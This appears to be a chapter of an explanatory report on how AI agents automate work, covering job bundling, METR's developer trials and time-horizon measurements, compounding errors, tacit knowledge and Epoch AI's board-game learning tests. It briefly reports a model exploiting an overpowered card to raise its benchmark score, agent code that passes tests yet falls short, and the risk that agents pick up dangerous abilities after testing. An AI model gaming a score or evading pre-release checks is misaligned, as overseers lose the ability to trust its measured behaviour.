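In a 40-hour week, the programmer used to spend 20 hours writing code and 20 hours debugging it. If debugging takes a third longer because the model's code is unfamiliar, it now fills about 27 hours, and the model saves 13 hours instead of 20. If debugging takes twice as long, it fills all 40 hours and the model saves nothing, so the programmer might as well go on writing the code. Once AI can also debug, automating that second task frees the whole week.

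This differs from chaining because better instructions and quicker checks would make a hand-off easier but wouldn't give the programmer the understanding that comes from writing the code. *Workflows and Automation* also suggests that the effect could eventually favor AI. If machines learn from experience as people do, and one system can do a wider range of tasks than any single person, automating two jobs could add more than twice as much output as automating one.

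### Strong and weak bundles

Some jobs cost much more to split into separate tasks than others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help a worker with one task or do it alone while the worker does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes over one and the worker's job gets narrower. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work, but the worker still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of what customers pay for it.

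Garicano gives two examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Booking flights and comparing hotel prices were easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment of US travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. Those who remain plan more elaborate trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. In accounting, he considers the clerk's work of recording transactions and reconciling ledgers a weak bundle, and the accountant's job a strong one because the accountant also applies tax law to a particular client and signs the audit that the bank relies on.

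Three things hold a bundle together in this account. The first is unpredictable demand. Wu, one of Garicano's coauthors, spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialized AI model for two years. The model handled routine calls well, but a routine call can turn delicate without warning. A senior manager said that separating the two kinds of call would require so much switching between AI and people that "the coordination cost would be too high". The second is the kind of learning Trammell describes, such as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The third is that it can be hard to tell who contributed what. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and it turns out to be wrong, the client will want to know who is responsible.

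The theory is easier to apply in hindsight. It is now clear that travel bookings were a weak bundle, but it would be more useful to know this beforehand. Garicano acknowledged a lack of good research on which bundles will survive in a July 2026 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). Unpredictability alone also doesn't make a job safe. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's example of a receptionist. Every visit is different, but a kiosk may still replace the receptionist because little of the work is mentally demanding.

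### Who decides, and who answers for it?

Some coordination problems come from people wanting different things. Garicano describes a building contract that sets a delivery date in March but doesn't cover the day the electrician and the plumber need the same wall. Someone must have the authority to decide what the contract left open. He argues in Silicon Continent that this authority depends more on institutions than on intelligence. People accept a decision they dislike if they consider the process fair and can hold the decision-maker accountable. A court can order a manager to pay, and a firm can dismiss one, but neither can do this to an AI agent. Garicano thinks AI could in principle gain this authority, but it would need equivalents of the company registers, professional licenses and courts that took centuries to develop for people.

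Agents can also work with other agents, which could remove many of the coordination problems that keep tasks bundled into one job. Garicano's example, as Coy retells it, is a historian who knows only about May 13, 1775. However deep that knowledge went, it wouldn't be worth the trouble of consulting the specialists on May 12 and May 14. AI agents can coordinate with very little effort, since one can pass a complete file to another in seconds. Coy calls coordination with AI nearly free. Garicano considers easier coordination a bigger threat to workers than automation, because firms could then remove one task after another from a job until little of it was left.

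But easy communication doesn't settle a conflict. Suppose one of the wholesale firm's agents proposes paying suppliers early to get a discount, while another proposes keeping the cash in the bank. The agents may find a good compromise, but the owner has to decide how much risk the firm should take. Agents acting for different firms may also have the same reasons to mislead each other as their owners do.

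For a long time, a person will probably still have to be responsible for the accounts, but if AI prepares them well enough, it may take far fewer accountants to sign them.

### METR's trials with software developers

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and expected most of them to take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used AI worked with the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

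With AI, the tasks took 19 percent longer, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown. They thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating its effect by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). A plausible explanation for the slowdown is the time it takes to hand off work. The developers knew their code very well, and describing a change to a model and then checking its attempt can take longer than making the change.

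That result is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut time per task by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

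METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also lowered the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some developers also ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so nobody could say exactly how long either had taken.

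METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that these figures differ partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that adds little to a research project. The answers are weak evidence of the size of AI's effect, since the developers in the first trial had misjudged even its direction. METR's own staff, who presumably had that trial in mind, reported the smallest gains.

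A more recent pilot avoided both self-reports and the need to find people willing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot suggests that a better model can still save people a lot of time on work they share with AI, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a script's running time is unusually easy to check.

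### The cost of reorganizing a firm

Cheaper hand-offs and longer chains often require a firm to change how it works, which costs money before it saves any. Suppose that redesigning the wholesale firm's bookkeeping takes 300 hours of staff time and then saves 15 hours a week. The firm will break even after 20 weeks. If a better AI model makes the new arrangement obsolete in week 15, the firm will have recovered only 225 of the 300 hours and might have done better to wait.

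Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a graph that dips before it climbs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described it in 2021 for general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains at first and much larger ones after firms had rebuilt production around them. Demirer and colleagues see a similar pattern in their thresholds. Their short-run model explains the slow start and later acceleration better than the dip, which comes from the cost of switching arrangements. In the model, firms can switch for free and never have to use AI at a loss.

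That cost can be high because the parts of an organization depend on one another. To rebuild a firm around AI, managers may have to change its tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines all at once, as Coy notes, and they can't test each change separately. An established firm also has to keep serving its customers during the change.

A new firm can avoid much of this. It has no old jobs to redesign or staff to retrain, and it can choose suppliers and software that suit AI agents from the start. Garicano expects some entrepreneurs to use AI to run companies that once required a team. If enough of them succeed, AI could spread through an industry faster than its established firms can reorganize.

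But founders also have to find out which arrangements work. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that technology benefits firms mainly when they reorganize around it. The startups all had the same AI tools and training, and differed only in what their founders learned about organizing production around the tools. New firms also face ordinary obstacles. A wholesaler with one owner and a dozen AI agents might have very low bookkeeping costs from its first day, but would still need a warehouse, credit from its suppliers and customers willing to switch.

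## Do small errors add up over long work?

An agent that closes the wholesale firm's accounts by itself has to get a long series of steps right, with nobody checking in between. Suppose there are 100 steps, a single mistake spoils the accounts, and the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. The accounts then come out right only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, they come out right 90 percent of the time. If p is the chance of getting a step right and n is the number of steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

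pⁿ

This is the same multiplication as in Kremer's O-ring model, with chances of success in place of quality. An agent with success rate p per step has even odds of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent, 138 at 99.5 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of work an agent can complete at those odds. Two AI models that score 99 and 99.9 percent on single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but the second can do work ten times as long.

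The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the agent never corrects its mistakes. None of these assumptions is quite true, so the formula could be badly wrong about real work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements come from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with software developers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

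METR's suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score every one of them. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempt to go on, a researcher estimates the time. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve amounts to

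chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, it comes to about 71 minutes. Those values are close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which were 12 hours at 50 percent success and a little over an hour at 80 percent.

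This isn't equivalent to a day and a half of an employee's work, because the people METR timed had never seen the projects before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult.

### Running out of long tasks

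None of those 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and few come close. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, cuts the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

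*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, uses a suite of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. But for most tasks in the new suite, the time a person would need is an estimate.

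Cost is one reason to estimate task lengths instead of timing people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. But estimates are noisy. METR calculated that 80 percent of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by 30 percent, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction as large as 60 percent or none at all.

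Other corrections have the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for people who tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. So the trend, which forecasters extend to predict when AI will automate research, is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

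### A half-life for AI agents

Why should an agent that can do a day's work have trouble with two days' work? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave a simple answer. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in any minute. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. The chance of completing a task of length t is

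(½)^(t/T)

where T, the agent's half-life, is also its 50 percent horizon. Each additional stretch of length T halves the chance of success.

Setting the formula equal to another success rate p and solving for t gives a horizon of T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The multiplier is 0.322 for 80 percent and 0.0145, or about 1/70, for 99 percent. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 percent reliable only on tasks of 14 minutes.

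The rule fitted the early data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For Opus 4.6, it predicts nearly 4 hours, but METR measured a little over one hour.

Some of the second discrepancy comes from METR's choice of curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks of a few minutes that should have been easy, and these failures flattened the whole curve. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Under Ord's rule, a 9-hour horizon implies an 80 percent horizon of 2.9 hours, which is much closer to the recalculated figure.

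Ord has since given up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if it is higher. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported in February 2026. The change makes a big difference to an agent with a 16-hour horizon:

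| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The bottom row deserves little trust, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord found that they can differ by a factor of 20 on the 99 percent horizon. METR doesn't publish a figure at that level because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A firm therefore can't use a time horizon to judge whether an agent will get the payroll right 99 times out of 100.

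### What a falling failure rate means

The obvious explanation is that agents repair their mistakes. An agent that runs its code, gets an error message and fixes the bug has made a mistake without failing the task. People seem to be better at this over long stretches. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on less than 1 percent of the 12-hour tasks. Hamilton's k for people is about 0.37. If an agent and a person had the same 50 percent horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

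But the same two departures from Ord's original rule can appear even if the agent never corrects a mistake. Ord pointed out that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50 percent horizon across all tasks is about 3 hours. A constant failure rate would then predict a success rate of 2.5 percent on 16-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 25 percent because it still completes half of the easier kind. Its 80 percent horizon is only 40 minutes, compared with the 58 minutes that Ord's rule would give. The human figures have a similar weakness, since they combine people of different abilities.

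METR's results show that failures cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50 percent figure mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and to a lesser extent chance on any one task. Running the agent again won't help much on tasks it failed every time.

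A sequence of tasks can be more likely to succeed as a whole when failures cluster than when they are independent. If ten tasks each succeed 90 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten succeed 35 percent of the time. If a common cause, such as a misread instruction, makes them either all fail or all succeed, all ten succeed 90 percent of the time.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The parts of its long tasks are supposed to depend on each other, as in debugging a complicated system where every fix uncovers another problem. These tasks can require more understanding as well as more steps, and an agent may fail because it reaches a step it would never get right.

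The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

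How often agents fail also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent time horizons on the work employees actually give to agents. The horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

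Those ratios are uncertain because Naam's METR-based figures are extrapolated from a separate index of AI capability, and critics objected that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks strongly affect an 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible at any length and the rest follow Ord's original rule, the horizon shrinks by almost three-quarters. If more than 20 percent are impossible, there is no 80 percent horizon. Even so, it would take many impossible tasks to explain a gap this large, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Task length is probably a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed at a task in a real workplace.

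### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

One way to separate a task's length from its difficulty is to make every step easy. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave AI models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the models received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

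Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn, as the pⁿ formula predicts. The "illusion" in the title is that progress can appear to level off on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of work a model can do is still growing fast.

The formula also left out a decline in accuracy per turn as the work went on. This decline was partly because longer records are harder for models to handle. But when Sinha and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns, they found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. They call this self-conditioning. Making the models bigger didn't eliminate it, but models trained to reason at length before answering were much less susceptible.

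Most current agents reason in this way, and a sensible agent would write a short program to add the numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a mechanism than of how often agents go wrong today. If self-conditioning dominated in METR's tasks, the failure rate should rise as a task went on, with k above 1, but Hamilton found the opposite for every model. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could be hiding some of the effect. When self-conditioning does occur, fixing an error may not be enough if the bad attempt stays in the agent's record. A scaffold that restarts the agent from a corrected summary might work better.

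### Silent errors

A mistake is much less likely to ruin the work if someone notices it. If the bookkeeping agent records a payment of $540 as $450, the ledger no longer matches the bank statement, and the agent can look for the cause. If it records a van repair as a purchase of stock, the ledger still matches the statement, and the mistake goes into the tax return.

If the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and repairs a share d of its mistakes, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired mistakes is (1 − 0.01 × (1 − d))¹⁰⁰. With no repairs, this is the original 37 percent. Repairing half of the mistakes raises it to 61 percent, and repairing nine-tenths raises it to 90 percent, the same as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth. Better checking can therefore let an agent do longer work even if it makes mistakes just as often.

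How soon the agent finds a mistake also matters. In the table, the agent redoes all its work since the last check whenever it finds one.

| When mistakes come to light | Average number of steps to finish | Chance that the finished work is right |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 101 | 100% |
| At a check after every 10 steps | 111 | 100% |
| At a check after all 100 steps | 273 | 100% |
| Never | 100 | 37% |

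An agent loses very little time to visible mistakes if it finds them early, and silent mistakes don't slow it down at the time. A firm that judged its agent by speed would therefore prefer the last row.

The table assumes that the checks catch every error, which is unlikely when the agent checks its own work. If it classified the van repair as stock because it misunderstood the firm's rules, it will probably approve the entry on a second look, and so may another copy of the same AI model. A bank statement is a better check because it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding, but it doesn't show what the payment was for.

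## What do experienced workers know that task descriptions leave out?

An agent keeping the books for a wholesale firm recorded a van repair as stock. The bank statement listed the payee only as Harmon & Sons, which the firm's bookkeeper knew was the garage around the corner. No task description mentioned this because nobody had needed to write it down until the agent took over the ledger.

Tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, is what skilled people know how to do but can't fully explain. People often use the term more loosely to include facts like the one about the garage, which the bookkeeper could explain in one sentence. The difference matters for automation because an agent that lacks a fact needs a different remedy from one that lacks a skill.

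### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that studying the theory of the motorcar doesn't make anyone a skilled driver. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named the idea after him and used it to explain why nonroutine work had been hard to computerize. The routine tasks that programmers could automate were often clerical or production tasks in the middle of the pay scale. A lawyer's judgment and the everyday adaptability of a cleaner or a waiter were both hard to turn into rules, and employment grew at both ends of the pay scale.

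In 2014, computer scientists were already trying to get around the paradox with machines that learn from human examples, but Autor still thought the obstacles were immense for tasks that require adaptability, common sense or creativity.

### Skills, facts and standards

The term "tacit knowledge" refers to at least three different things. One is skill that nobody can state. A bookkeeper with twenty years' experience may suspect that an invoice is fraudulent before working out why. The bookkeeper can offer reasons if asked, such as a round amount or an odd typeface, but a beginner who checked every invoice for those signs would miss most frauds and accuse many honest suppliers.

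The garage is an example of a local fact that nobody wrote down. Each such fact is easy to state, but a firm may have hundreds of them, and it's hard to know which ones an agent needs until it makes a mistake.

Experienced workers also know what counts as good work in a particular place. The wholesale firm's owner reads the monthly accounts for ten minutes before calling the bank, and wants any bad news on the first page. Accounts can be correct in every figure and still be no use to the owner if a large unpaid debt first appears on page six. The owner may never have put this preference into words, but would notice the problem at once. Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort, is partly knowledge of this kind.

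New employees usually acquire skills by practicing and local facts by asking. They tend to learn the standards when someone sends their work back.

### Does missing knowledge block whole-job automation?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. Doing a whole job well takes knowledge that no task description contains.
2. A machine can use only knowledge that somebody has stated.
3. Nobody will write down enough of the facts particular to one workplace.
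4. AI can't pick up the rest by doing the job, as a new employee does.

If all four are true, AI can't do the whole job, however good it gets at the tasks on the list.

Most jobs require unwritten knowledge, but firms can reduce the amount. If the wholesale firm made everyone enter a purpose with each payment, neither a person nor an agent would need to know about the garage.

AI models can use knowledge that nobody has stated, which the computers of the 1990s mostly could not. A developer can train a model on many invoices, each labeled honest or fraudulent. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its guesses match the labels. Nobody has to state a rule, and often nobody could state one afterwards. The method needs many reliably labeled examples, so it works less well when the right answer is rare, disputed or slow to come to light. If nobody discovered half of the past frauds,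 those invoices will be labeled honest, and the model will learn to approve others like them.

The firm may already have most local facts on record without realizing it. Twenty years of ledgers show every earlier payment to Harmon & Sons and the category the bookkeeper chose. An agent that searched them would probably categorize the van repair correctly even if nobody mentioned the garage. Firms can also save emails and record calls. But records tend to capture decisions better than the reasons for them. The ledger shows that one customer always gets 60 days to pay, but not that the owner granted this as a favor after a fire and now regrets it. Workers who expect an agent to replace them also have little reason to fill such gaps.

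A model must then be able to use what the firm has collected. Some current models can read about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, roughly the text of several long novels. When the material is longer, a scaffold can search the files or replace older text with a summary. Storage is therefore a much smaller problem than it was a few years ago. But the agent still has to look up Harmon & Sons, and it may not do so if the name sounds like a supplier of stock.

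None of these replies fully addresses standards, because an agent can have all the facts and skill it needs and still produce work that nobody wants.

### Code that works but isn't good enough

The clearest measurements come from software, where a program can test whether code works but a person usually decides whether to accept it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' automatic tests, which it couldn't see, in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

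All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need roughly 26 minutes to fix each submission, about a third of the average time it had taken to do a task from scratch.

Missing local facts are an unlikely explanation, since METR had checked that the tasks didn't require private information. Both projects discussed their work in public, and the agent could have seen from the existing code what a finished contribution looked like. METR also thought it somewhat unlikely that tidy code and documentation would matter less once AI does most of the programming, since both become more useful as a project grows.

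Those results are for an early-2025 model and a very small sample. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes addressed 95 problems in three projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

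The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. So even experienced maintainers don't apply one fixed standard. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent. After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

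Maintainers rejected some code because it had bugs that the tests missed or because it broke something else, not because it fell short of unstated standards. But newer models were also getting better at meeting those standards. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to satisfy a maintainer, but more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

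All of these models are now more than a year old, and each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a change after getting comments on it. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems and doesn't claim the agents were incapable of meeting the standard. Still, an agent that needs the same comments on every change is much less useful than a colleague who needs them only once.

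### Can AI improve with practice?

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player travels through a wilderness to complete missions. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it relies on cards, so trouble interpreting images shouldn't hold them back much. The part Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

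In the first version of the test, EBR-bench, each model played the board game 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and it could take notes. Only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted, so it could use the rest to experiment. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat. All three finished far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

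The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. Fatigue takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards per round and an expert loses about 0.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert. They also rarely tried new strategies. A player chooses a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst, but each model used the same type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

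Epoch then gave the models all the advice that one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. The small gain may reflect Polanyi's point that a manual can't fully teach a skill such as driving, but the advice may also have been poor. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and it helped more.

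The July result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that scores rose sharply with the release of GPT-6 Astra, which found a way to exploit one very powerful card. Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Spotting such a shortcut is arguably what experience is for, and the best human participant also used the card. On average, frontier models now score above the median human participant, and they occasionally match the best.

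Because a model with a high score may have been good from the start, Epoch measures learning by comparing the model's score after eight practice games with its score in a separate run without practice. In July, practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one setting, and other leading models achieved two or three more. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

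The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's human trial, which measured each person's learning against their first two games. The players knew those games wouldn't count, and if they took them less seriously, their improvement looks larger than it was.

We can therefore no longer assume that AI can't learn by doing, at least in a game with fixed rules. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* uses tasks closer to real work, letting an agent run for at least 12 hours and improve its result as feedback comes in. *EdgeBench* estimates that leading agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025. Both benchmarks give the agent a score to improve, which many jobs don't provide.

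### What learning on the job would add

An agent that learns would need much less supervision. If a new agent at the wholesale firm makes 20 mistakes a month because it doesn't know the firm, and each takes the bookkeeper 10 minutes to correct, the corrections take 40 hours over the first year. If the agent learned enough from them to halve its mistakes every month, the corrections would take less than 7 hours. Unlike a person, the agent could also pass everything it had learned to a copy of itself. But testing it before release would be less useful, since it might later pick up abilities, including dangerous ones, that it didn't have during the test.

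The simplest method is to let the agent keep notes and read them before it starts work. Notes take little effort to keep, and the bookkeeper can check and correct them. They suit local facts well, since a fact like "Harmon & Sons is the garage" fits on one line. Keeping them useful takes some skill. An outside auditor who examined EBR-bench in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Newer models do this better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played a set of unfamiliar games. Astra chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves.

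Notes contain only what the agent can put into words, which is a limitation if Polanyi was right. Showing the model examples instead can help. Given three years of monthly accounts that the owner liked, it may be able to imitate them without anyone explaining what makes them good. This requires having the right examples, and the model may copy the wrong feature, such as the length of the report.

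A model can also be trained further on the firm's own records and corrections. This changes the model itself, so it could in principle learn skills that nobody can describe. But further training usually takes more examples than a small firm has, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Someone would have to test the model again after every update, which is one reason firms don't let their agents retrain every night.

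The main difficulty in training models to meet standards is getting feedback. Developers have improved models rapidly on tasks that a program can score, and METR suggested in 2025 that this might partly explain why its agent was better at writing code that worked than at writing good code. When a program can't score the work, another AI model can judge it, but its feedback will be about as good as its sense of what the owner wants.

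### Which kind of knowledge is still missing?

Unstated skill was the original obstacle, but it now explains little of the gap in office work. Models learn such skills from examples, often without anyone trying to teach them. Agents still make many mistakes about local facts, mostly because firms haven't given them the right records or lasting memory. An agent couldn't work out who Harmon & Sons are by being more intelligent, but it could look them up in the old ledgers.

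Standards are harder to supply. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much background as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. A follow-up with newer models had a similar outcome. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

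Epoch is one organization judging work by its own standards, and in the October test the models had one attempt and no help, which would be hard for most new employees too. Still, a weak experimental design is more likely to reflect poor judgment about which results would be worth having than a lack of background.

A new bookkeeper learns what the owner wants by getting the monthly accounts wrong a few times. An agent that remembers corrections could learn it the same way, but there are only twelve sets of accounts a year, and the owner may fix the first page without saying why.

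## How well do AI agents do complete pieces of paid work?

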